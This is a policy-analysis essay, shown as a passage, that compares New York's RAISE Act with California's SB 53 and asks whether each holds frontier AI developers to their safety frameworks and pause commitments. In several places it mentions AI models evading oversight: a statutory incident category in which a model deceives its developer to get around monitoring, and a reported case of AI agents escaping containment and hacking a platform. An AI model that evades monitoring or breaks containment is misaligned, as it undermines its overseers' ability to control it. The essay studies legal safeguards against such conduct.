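# Whether New York's RAISE Act Binds Frontier AI Developers More Tightly Than California's SB 53

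## Safety frameworks, pause commitments and California's SB 53

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and few companies can afford to train them. California was the first American state to make those companies legally accountable for how they manage catastrophic risk. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) takes effect on January 1, 2027. The two laws impose nearly the same central duty on large developers, which is to publish a safety framework and follow it.

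The two laws are so similar that, for most purposes, their differences are a matter for compliance departments. They matter more for a developer's commitment to stop training or releasing a model when stated safety conditions are not met. A company that keeps such a commitment can lose its lead over rivals, so a weak law is unlikely to ensure that it does. How much New York's law adds depends on how firmly California's already holds developers to these commitments.

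### Frameworks and pause commitments

A frontier AI framework is a document that sets out how a developer assesses, manages and mitigates catastrophic risks. It usually names dangerous capabilities, such as giving expert-level help to someone building a biological weapon. For each capability, it describes the tests the developer will run and the safeguards the developer wants in place before it further trains or releases a model with that capability. A pause commitment is a promise to stop training the model, or to hold it back from release, if the tests find the capability before the safeguards are ready. The pause lasts until they are ready.

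Developers wrote the first safety frameworks voluntarily. In the findings of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), lawmakers acknowledged that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but complained that some still reported too little or inconsistently. Nobody outside the companies could require them to report more. *Introducing SB53 info*, a LessWrong post published while the bill was pending, said no law guaranteed that a developer was following its safety policy or that its model card (the document describing a model's tests and limits) was accurate.

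A voluntary pause commitment is weakest when it is triggered, because the powerful new capability that triggers it is also one customers will pay for. If rivals that made no such promise are close behind, they will soon release something just as capable, so the developer that pauses loses revenue and market position while the public faces much the same danger. Managers who made the promise sincerely can then argue that keeping it helps nobody. The developer also runs the tests, decides whether the condition for pausing has been met, and can rewrite the commitment. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped its unilateral pause commitment in February 2026. Without a law, the deterrent to breaking such a commitment is damage to the developer's reputation among customers and staff. A statute can add a penalty, but how much that deters a developer depends on how likely the penalty is to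 be imposed.

Some retreats from a promise are reasonable, though. A developer may set a threshold early, when it knows very little, and later learn that models can cross it without causing harm. A law that froze frameworks would hold companies to obsolete rules and lead them to promise very little. The second problem also applies, in a milder form, to any law that makes published promises enforceable.

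### From a veto to "trust but verify"

California's first attempt went further than SB 53. In 2024 both chambers passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the most powerful models to conduct safety testing, undergo annual third-party audits, and maintain the ability to shut a model down promptly (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. The group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), based its principles on an ethos of "trust but verify", and Wiener wrote SB 53 to put them into law. A California State Assembly committee analysis called the new bill much narrower than its predecessor and "very light-touch". Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025. He also said that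 it "does a little, not enough", as quoted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI).

*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, sets out the reasoning behind SB 53's light touch (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). It describes an evidence dilemma for policymakers: AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench the wrong measures, while late rules may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so they design their own risk management and disclose the basis for it, and government bodies check their claims. The report's contributors have inside knowledge of the field, but also ties to it. After their work on the report, one joined the state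 office that receives SB 53's incident reports, another joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group joined OpenAI.

Opinions on the design differ roughly according to what people want from a first law. John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten governance principles, including safety and accountability, and found only partial or vague alignment. These judgments are compatible, because a statute can be a sensible way to gather evidence and still be a poor way to hold a company to a costly promise such as a pause commitment.

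How tightly a law holds a developer to its word comes down to five tests:

1. Coverage: which companies and which conduct does the duty reach, and does it reach a pause commitment?
2. Detection: how does a breach come to light?
3. Enforcer: who can act on a breach?
4. Sanction: what can the enforcer impose?
5. Durability: how easily can the developer, or a higher government, remove the duty?

### Coverage: which companies and which promises

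SB 53 has two tiers of coverage, and New York uses the same threshold for the upper one. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, general in its output and adaptable to many tasks. The framework duty applies only to large frontier developers, which are frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

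The whole framework depends on the definition of catastrophic risk, which is the same in both states. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information already available in similar form elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and falls in the value of a company's shares. Because the thresholds apply to a single incident, ten thousand small, separate frauds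 by one model would not qualify, whatever their total damage.

Within that field, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes how it approaches ten topics. The framework must cover the thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities, the mitigations based on the results of those assessments, and the review of those mitigations when the developer decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. It must also cover the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the response to critical safety incidents, and internal governance. Finally, the developer must explain how it draws on national and international standards, how it will update the framework, and how it handles risks from internal use, including the risk that a model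 gets around oversight.

SB 53 requires a developer to describe its "approaches" to thresholds, a word that *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a plain-language guide to the text, puts in quotation marks. The developer does not have to set thresholds at any particular level, and its framework could address all ten listed topics with weak measures. SB 53 also does not prescribe a pause. Moses observes that nothing in California law sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release. In November 2026, state officials recommended that the state, instead of the companies, set baseline standards for everyone, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Those recommendations are not yet law.

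A pause commitment is therefore binding in California only if the developer chose to make one and put it in its safety framework. Developers must comply with their frameworks, which the statute defines as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. A promise to halt in that document fits the definition. The same promise in a chief executive's essay is not part of the framework, and only the ban on false statements, discussed below, could apply to it. Training is a harder case than release, because none of the ten required topics covers how a developer decides whether to keep training. A framework can omit that decision and still be complete. But if it does include a promise to stop a training run, the developer must comply with that promise as with the rest of the document.

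A commitment's wording matters as much as its placement. An enforcer can check whether a company kept the promise "We will not release the model until an outside team has confirmed the safeguards," but under "We will delay release if we judge the risk unacceptable," the enforcer must prove what the company judged. Because a breach can now cost money, lawyers have good reason to prefer the second wording, and SB 53 gives them no incentive to use the first. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list how detailed frameworks should be and which companies the policies should cover among the choices that California has yet to settle. If the state accepts general language, the duty to comply will be hard to enforce.

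Several other duties surround the framework, and some of them reach smaller frontier developers too.

| Duty under SB 53 | Who owes it | When, and to whom |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | On the developer's website, with a review at least once a year |
| Publish a transparency report on a new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of risk assessments | To the public, before or at release |
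| Summarize assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | To the Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
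| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management | All frontier developers; for large ones the ban extends to statements about following their frameworks | At all times |

SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, although some of its duties also apply to smaller ones. A company with $400 million in revenue and a model above the computing threshold must report a critical safety incident, but SB 53 sets no fine for failing to report one.

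### Detection: how a breach comes to light

No state inspector checks whether a developer is following its framework. ARI considers this a central defect because enforcement has to start from media reports, whistleblower tips, or the attorney general's own suspicions. That is broadly right, though enforcement could also start from the developer's own publications.

When a large developer releases a model, its transparency report must summarize the risk assessments it made under the framework and their results. The report must also state how far outside evaluators were involved and what other steps the developer took to meet the framework's requirements for that model. Outsiders can compare the report with the framework to look for gaps, but the developer only has to provide summaries. It may also redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security,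 provided that it describes and justifies the redactions and keeps the full version for five years. A developer that broke a promise about release has to account for itself when it releases the model. If it continued a training run that it had promised to stop, the public would have nothing to compare with the framework until a model came out, perhaps many months later.

The ban on materially false or misleading statements means that a company that ignores its framework but reports that it followed it commits a second violation, which may be easier to prove than the first. The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but careless claim would not qualify. The ban does little against a sincere pause commitment that a company later withdraws. A company that promised a pause in 2025, meant it and had grounds for it made no false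 statement that year, even if it changed its mind in 2026.

Breaking a pause commitment is not in itself a reportable incident under SB 53. The law defines a critical safety incident as one of four things: unauthorized access to model weights that results in death or bodily injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized; loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury; or a model's use of deception against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit it, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Only the fourth can happen before any harm occurs. A developer that releases a model it had promised to withhold therefore has no incident to report to the Office of Emergency Services unless one of these four also occurs.

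The definition has already proved narrow in practice. When OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the state said the episode fell short of SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Wiener said it was a mistake to settle for the narrower law. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, who otherwise defend the design, write that California must ensure the government receives enough information on serious incidents. Even a report that is filed may prompt no action. State laws require developers to report incidents but don't settle what investigation follows or what evidence developers must keep (LaRoche, 2026, *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*). In California, the initial report needs little more than the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short plain statement.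 The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public will learn even less. Starting on January 1, 2027, the office must give the legislature and the governor an anonymized, aggregated account each year.

A developer's own employees are the most likely source of evidence that it has broken a training pause. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to silence or punish a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a superior or colleague with authority to investigate. A departure from the framework is itself a violation, so the employee need not show that it was dangerous. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel,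 give the person who reports monthly updates, and share the disclosures every quarter with officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing.

SB 53's whistleblower protections are strong but cover a narrow group of employees. Once a covered employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal or other retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way regardless. Courts can award attorney's fees and grant injunctions that stay in force during an appeal. But the protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, a limit that Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) traces to late amendments. An engineer who keeps a training run going past the promised stopping point may know more about the breach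 than anyone on the safety team and still not be covered. SB 53 expressly preserves California's general whistleblower statute for other employees who report violations, so "illusion" is an overstatement. Such an engineer still lacks the guaranteed anonymous channel inside the company and SB 53's protection for reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law.

Independent audits would fill much of the gap, and California has begun to prepare for them. Newsom recently signed two bills on the subject, though neither requires developers to hire an auditor, as Moses stresses. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-recognized verification organizations, with the criteria for recognizing them due on May 1, 2027. AB 1405 sets up a registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, starting in 2029. The November recommendations would make independent testing compulsory throughout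 training, development and release, which would for the first time let an outsider notice if a developer broke a commitment to pause training. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues point out that the state still has to strengthen its ecosystem for evaluating models, so a mandate passed now could take effect before enough people are able to carry it out.

### Enforcer and sanction: one office, one million dollars

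Only the California attorney general can sue for civil penalties under SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports and can share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but it cannot sue. Members of the public can report an incident to the office, but the act gives them no further recourse if the state does not respond. Employees can sue over retaliation against them, as Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* also notes, but they cannot sue to make the company follow its framework.

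The attorney general also cannot make rules on the act's definitions. Earlier drafts gave the office that power, according to *California's SB 53*, a guide by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank on data and technology policy. The final version replaced it with annual recommendations from the Department of Technology to the legislature, the first due by January 1, 2027. No agency can issue a general rule on how specific a framework must be or when a change to it counts as material, so developers will learn the answers from lawsuits or new legislation.

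The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and is capped at $1 million per violation. It applies to a developer that fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. For a company that only just qualifies as a large frontier developer, the maximum for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue, and the leading developers are far larger. SB 53 does not define what counts as a single violation. If a developer releases a model that its framework required it to withhold and leaves it available for sixty days, a court could count one violation or sixty. The maximum penalty would then be $1 million or $60 million, a difference that could determine whether the company's board discusses the issue at all.

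Fines are also the only sanction that SB 53 gives the attorney general. The act contains no power to order a developer to reverse a release or stop a training run. Its duties apply in addition to those under other laws, so the attorney general might try to get an injunction under one of those. The November recommendations would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Under the present law, a developer that breaks a pause commitment can pay the penalty and carry on. Steptoe lists lost goodwill among the possible consequences of noncompliance, and a public finding that a famous company broke its own safety rules could well hurt it more than the fine, but such a finding would require the attorney general to take up the case.

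### Durability: changing the promise or displacing the law

Under SB 53, a developer that no longer wants to be bound by a pause commitment can change its framework at any time, which is easier than breaking the commitment. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. It does not need approval or have to give advance notice, and no official is responsible for judging whether the justification is adequate.

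Suppose a framework bars the release of any model that crosses a biological-weapons threshold until an outside team has tested the safeguards. A developer that releases such a model on March 10 without the test has failed to comply with its framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty. But if the board removes the requirement on March 9, the release is consistent with the amended framework, and the company has until April 8 to publish the new text and its reasons. The statute's wording supports treating that release as compliant, but it also supports an attorney general's argument that the published version binds the company until the company replaces it, because the statute ties the duty to comply to a document that the public can read.

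Other provisions limit this maneuver. The transparency report is due by the day of release and must describe how the developer met its framework for that model, so the company could hardly stay silent on March 10 about what it had changed the day before. If it left the old framework on its website and presented it as current, it would risk making a misleading statement. The justification for the change is also a statement about managing catastrophic risk, so the company cannot lawfully give a safety reason for a change it made to beat a competitor. It can give the competitive reason openly, and a candid sentence saying that rivals have not paused and that pausing alone would achieve little appears to satisfy the act in full.

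The framework must also describe how the developer revisits and updates it. A company could use this description to bind itself, for example by writing that no pause commitment may change without ninety days' public notice. Skipping the notice would then be a breach, but the company could amend the notice rule first, because that rule is also part of the framework. SB 53 therefore ensures only that a developer can no longer drop a promise silently, and that critics, employees and customers get a dated text and a stated reason to argue with.

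California's legislature may tighten these rules. Besides the governor's recommendations, the idea has some industry support. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI urged lawmakers in August 2026 to amend SB 53 and expand its safeguards. Timing is an obstacle because, as Moses notes, California bills ordinarily take effect the following January, and an earlier start generally needs a two-thirds vote or some other exceptional route.

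Federal action could weaken SB 53. The law does not apply where federal law preempts it, as would be true even without the clause saying so, or where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body. For incident reports, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal standard that is at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer that opts into that standard complies with the state's reporting rules by meeting the federal ones, and violates SB 53 if it fails to meet them. SB 53 has no comparable option for the framework duty. Congress could remove that duty, and the Department of Justice already has an AI litigation task force with California's laws among its targets.

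## New York's RAISE Act before and after its amendment

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing unreasonably dangerous models, regardless of what the developers had promised in their own safety documents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on condition that lawmakers rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The amended RAISE Act replaces the ban with California's framework duty.

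The legislature had already removed annual audits and employee protections, the two provisions most likely to expose a broken pause commitment, before the bill reached the governor. Some accounts wrongly blame that deal for everything the bill lost.

### What the legislature cut first

State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the bill on March 27, 2025, and Alex Bores sponsored it in the Assembly. Bores wrote in a memo that AI companies should have a safety plan, have a third party review it, disclose major security incidents, and not fire employees who flag risks.

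The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as first printed, made all four mandatory. A large developer's "safety and security protocol", the forerunner of the frontier AI framework, had to state its requirements specifically enough for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed them. An independent auditor with access to unredacted material had to check the company's compliance with the act every year and list any failures in a report, which the company had to publish with redactions. The bill protected employees who warned the company or the attorney general of a substantial risk, even if the company was breaking no law, and extended that protection to corporate officers and to contractors who worked on such risks. A company planning its first model of this size had to publish a protocol before training began.

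These provisions would have worked well for pause commitments. A promise to "delay release if we judge the risk unacceptable" would probably have failed the specificity rule, because outsiders could not tell whether the company had kept it. The auditor would have reviewed a more specific promise within a year. SB 53 has neither a specificity rule nor an audit requirement.

The maximum fine also depended on how much a developer had spent on computing to train its frontier models. It was 5 percent of that amount for a first violation and 15 percent for a later one, so a developer that had spent $1 billion would have faced up to $50 million and then up to $150 million.

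Much of this was gone by June 12, 2025, when both chambers passed the bill. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025), written that week, reported that amendments had removed the audit, which had raised concerns about cost and effectiveness, and the whistleblower section. Bores said his office believed New York's labor law already covered "most (if not all)" of the conduct in that section. The version that passed, S6953-B of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), also lacks the specificity rule and the duty to publish a protocol before training. It replaced the percentage fines with caps of $10 million and $30 million, which were lower for any developer that had spent more than $200 million on training.

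Several law-firm notes mix these versions up. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the 2026 amendment removed the audit and the employee section from the law Hochul had signed. It also says that law included a $5 million spending test for large developers, which appears in the March print but not in the bill that passed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an annual audit alongside the new oversight office and the reduced fines, a combination that none of these texts contains.

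### What the June bill would have done about a broken pause

The most important provision left in the June bill was a ban on deploying any frontier model that would pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm once deployed. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or from serious crimes that a model committed without meaningful human intervention. Under the bill's text, a court would have decided from the evidence whether the risk was unreasonable. MultiState described the ban as covering models that the developer itself determines to be too dangerous, but the text has no such condition.

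Deleting a pause commitment the day before a release may be enough to allow the release under SB 53, but the ban in the June bill would still have applied if the release was unreasonably dangerous. The developer also could not have avoided the ban by keeping the model for its own business, because "deploy" included the developer's own use for anything except training, development, evaluation or legal compliance. The ban did not cover training, so it would not have strengthened a promise to halt a training run.

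The ban would also have been hard to enforce, and developers could have broken some pause commitments lawfully. No court had decided what counts as an unreasonable risk from a frontier model, and the attorney general would have had to prove one, perhaps before anyone was hurt. A company that broke a pause commitment because rivals had already released equally capable models could have argued that its release added little danger. If someone else used the model to do harm, the bill held the developer responsible only if its conduct was a substantial factor in the harm and the misuse was foreseeable and preventable.

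The June bill had stronger remedies than the final law. Section 1422 let the attorney general seek "injunctive or declaratory relief" as well as fines, so a court could have ordered a developer to withdraw a model. For a company that abandons a promised pause to keep up with competitors, such an order is a much bigger threat than a fine, because the company would lose the release it broke its promise to make. The attorney general could also demand the safety protocol with only the redactions that federal law required. The bill also required developers to keep test records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests.

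Developers would also have had to report more events to the state: the theft or escape of model weights, a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and autonomous behavior that no user had requested. An event was reportable only if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but nobody had to have been injured. The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, which California considered below SB 53's reporting threshold, would probably have qualified. A company that overrode its own release rule might also have had to report a failure of administrative controls.

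The June bill was less explicit than SB 53, though, about a developer's duty to follow its own protocol. It required companies to "implement" a protocol, while SB 53 adds the words "comply with". An attorney general could have argued that a company that ignores its protocol has not implemented it, but SB 53's wording makes that argument unnecessary. The June bill also required a company to republish its protocol after a material change, but did not require it to give a reason for the change.

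### The December deal

New York governors can bargain over a bill after the legislature has passed it. The governor agrees to sign the bill if legislators promise to pass a chapter amendment, a second bill that changes the first. Legislators are not legally required to keep that promise, but MultiState noted that no legislature had broken it. Hochul had used chapter amendments more than any of her predecessors, for roughly one bill in seven.

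On December 9, 2025, Governor Hochul sent the RAISE Act back with its text crossed out and replaced almost word for word with SB 53, according to people who had seen the document and spoke to Axios for *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). AI companies had been urging her to follow California. That same week, a pro-AI political committee, Leading the Future, began running advertisements against Bores, a candidate for Congress. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes an initial stalemate in which the governor treated her draft as a best offer. The sponsors then won back a few provisions. Hochul signed the June text on December 19, eight days after President Trump issued an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws.

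Legislators introduced the chapter amendment in January 2026, and Hochul signed it on March 27, as Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was signed by Governor* (2026) records. The amendment repeals the June text and replaces it with a new one. The June text was to take effect on the ninetieth day after signing, which fell on March 19, so the deployment ban seems to have been in effect, on paper, for eight days before the amendment moved the effective date to January 1, 2027.

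One of Hochul's reasons for narrowing the bill was that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity," as she wrote in her approval message (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, 2025). This is a fair complaint about the deployment ban, since a company could not know in advance what a court would consider unreasonable, but it doesn't explain why the fines had to fall by 90 percent. The replacement is also not very specific, because it lets each developer choose its own thresholds.

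Her other reason was consistency. In a statement quoted in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), she said the new law would create a "unified benchmark" among the leading technology states while the federal government lagged behind. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed the alignment as a step away from a patchwork of state rules. Companies save work by writing one framework for both states, and a shared text gives opponents of state regulation less to object to. But a higher fine creates no paperwork for a company that obeys the law, and a company could comply with both SB 53 and a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, suspect a political motive, since SB 53's approach looked less vulnerable to an industry backlash.

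### What the amendment removed and what it copied

The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, omits the deployment ban, the duty to put appropriate safeguards in place before release, and the attorney general's right to see a nearly unredacted protocol. The maximum fines are now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each subsequent one. Section 1427, the enforcement provision, lets the attorney general sue for civil penalties but does not mention injunctions. The RAISE Act itself no longer provides for an injunction, but another section preserves remedies under existing law, so the attorney general may still be able to seek one that way.

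The amendments based coverage on revenue instead of spending on computing. The June bill applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, and it counted smaller models distilled from larger ones (trained to imitate them) if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing. The amended law uses California's revenue threshold and leaves out distillation. According to City & State New York, this benefits well-funded startups with little revenue and foreign developers, including Chinese ones, that tend to earn less. Such companies may still have the duties of smaller frontier developers, but they do not need a framework, so New York would not hold them to a pause commitment even if they made one.

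New York replaced all this with a near copy of California's system, most importantly the requirement that large developers comply with their own frameworks. The ten framework topics, the definition of a critical safety incident, the transparency reports, the ban on misleading statements and the rules on redacting or changing a framework all come from California's law.

The copied text improved on the June bill in some ways. It now explicitly requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, and failure to do so is a separate ground for a penalty. A company that drops a promise must give a reason. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, which the June bill did not require. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that developers no longer have to publish their safety plans before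 they release a model. This loss matters less than it seems, because the framework duty now applies to large frontier developers at all times, not only before a release.

New York also copied the main weakness of California's law, which is that a company can delete a pause commitment just before the release it would have blocked. Both sides could make the same arguments about the deletion as in California. The amended act no longer contains the deployment ban, so nothing else in it would prevent the release.

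### Where the two laws still differ

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Effective date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" ten topics | Describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same ten |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the state office agrees to |
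| Disclosure statement | None | Required of large developers, with renewal at least every two years and a fee |
| General rulemaking power | None | Held by the new office, DIGIT |
| Employee protections | For employees who work on critical safety risks | None in the act |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each subsequent one |
| Territory | No express limit | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
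| Universities | No exemption | Exempts academic AI research at New York institutions |
| Conflicting federal contracts | Exempt | No exemption |

New York's act caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a subsequent one. A court could impose much less after weighing the severity of the violation, although Davis Wright Tremaine writes of fines "starting at" $1 million. The act does not define a subsequent violation, which could mean any violation after the first or only one that follows a judgment. If a company breaks its framework in January and publishes a false account of it in February, the maximum fine for the false account is $3 million under the first reading and $1 million under the second.

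The 72-hour deadline runs from when a developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore cannot delay its report by putting off a formal finding. Both states have the same 24-hour rule for imminent dangers. New York also uses California's definition of an incident, so it will learn about the same few events sooner than California does. Breaking a pause commitment does not count as an incident in either state.

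The two laws also differ on who controls the timetable for summaries of risk from internal use, although Cooley says New York's requirement matches California's. In California, the developer specifies any alternative to the three-month schedule, according to the text reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. In New York, the developer has to request an alternative, such as reporting once a year, and the office has to agree. New York's rule could help to enforce a promise to stop training, because a developer may use an unreleased model internally for months, and the summaries are the only regular reports the state receives before release.

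A large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. This makes the statement look like a license, but it covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, not safety. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more, while a publicly traded one must list only holders of 50 percent or more, so many public companies will have no one to list. The office can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file, or $365,000 for a full year. The fee pays for the office, whose rulemaking power is a more important addition.

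Two of the differences, the territorial clause and the academic exemption, make New York's law narrower. The territorial clause could exclude a model that a company is still training and using entirely in other states, which is when a promise to stop training would matter. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) suggests that the same clause may help the law survive a constitutional challenge. The academic exemption has little practical effect for now because, although large universities can have revenue above $500 million, almost none can afford to train a model above the computing threshold.

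The missing employee protections are a more serious gap. Phillips-Robins and Singer think New York left them out because its existing whistleblower law may already apply, which is also what Bores's office argued. The argument is reasonable when a developer breaks its framework, because the breach violates the RAISE Act and an employee who reports it is reporting illegal conduct. It is weaker when an employee sees a danger that breaks no rule, for example after the company has lawfully deleted its pause commitment. The March 2025 version of the bill would have expressly protected that employee. Unlike SB 53, the New York law also does not require large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

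### Whether the framework duty is stricter in New York

New York's framework duty differs in wording from California's in two small ways. A developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the ten topics, while SB 53 requires a description of how it "approaches" them. City & State New York counted both changes among the sponsors' gains. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* nevertheless calls the two laws' required frameworks identical.

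The wording gives New York's attorney general an argument that California's attorney general lacks. Both states can penalize a developer that fails to publish a "compliant document". A framework containing only the sentence "We will delay release if we judge the risk unacceptable" arguably describes an approach, which may be enough in California. New York's attorney general could argue that it omits details the statute requires, such as who makes the judgment and which tests they rely on. The state could bring that case before the developer had broken any promise.

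But a company can supply detail without restricting its release decisions. It could add that a committee of five executives will review the results of three named tests, weigh them against the benefits of release and the progress of competitors, and decide by majority vote. This describes in detail how the company handles release decisions, but the committee could still release any model. Like SB 53, the act doesn't require a particular threshold or a promise to pause.

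A more detailed framework is easier to violate, and therefore easier to enforce. If a framework requires a committee to see three tests before voting and it votes after seeing only two, the company has failed to comply, and an outsider can establish that without proving what the executives believed about the risk. A developer will probably publish one framework for both states, so New York's wording would also give California's attorney general more specific promises to enforce. Lawyers could instead respond by describing the procedure at length and promising very little about the result, which would have the opposite effect.

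New York's duty is therefore slightly stricter about how a company describes its decisions, but it doesn't further limit what the company may decide. Whether the stricter description requirement has any practical effect depends on how much detail the state requires. The act doesn't define "in detail", but DIGIT could do so by rule.

### The sponsors' case for the result

Gounardes told City & State New York that legislators had passed "the strongest law in the country." The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), a press release from his office, bases that claim on the law's fee-funded office, more detailed safety plans, faster incident reports and higher fines for repeat violations, all of which are in the statute. The release also says the law widens access to critical safety incident reports. That is true at most within government, because the fee-funded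 office must consider passing reports to the attorney general, but the reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

The sponsors' claim was defensible as a comparison with SB 53 alone, though it left out California's whistleblower protections. It is now out of date. In July 2026, Illinois enacted a law requiring independent audits, which no other American jurisdiction required at the time, according to Dunne (2026).

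Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) reports that some AI safety advocates said the amendments had considerably watered down the June bill. They were right about pause commitments. The June bill's deployment ban and the power to seek an injunction could have stopped a release, and the provisions that the sponsors kept do not replace them. But the June bill might not have become law without the amendments. MultiState reports that Hochul threatened to veto the measure outright if she could not replace its text with California's. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a think tank's comparison of state bills, found that the strictest proposals had failed to gain traction, while modest ones that mirror industry practice had become law.

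Bores made a more modest claim than Gounardes, saying the deal had shown SB 53 to be "merely a first step" and not the ceiling some in the industry wanted. The rulemaking clause is the best support for this in New York's text. It lets DIGIT consider, without a new vote in the legislature, new reporting and publication requirements, including information about what happened after a critical safety incident and the transmission of frameworks to the office. The clause does not expressly authorize the office to restore the deployment ban or require a developer to pause.

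## New York's oversight office and its attorney general

DIGIT, the office with this rulemaking power, belongs to New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises banks, insurers and cryptocurrency businesses. In California, the emergency services office has the comparable job of receiving reports. DFS has fined companies millions of dollars for failing to follow its cybersecurity rules, so New York's choice of department looks like a large advantage over California.

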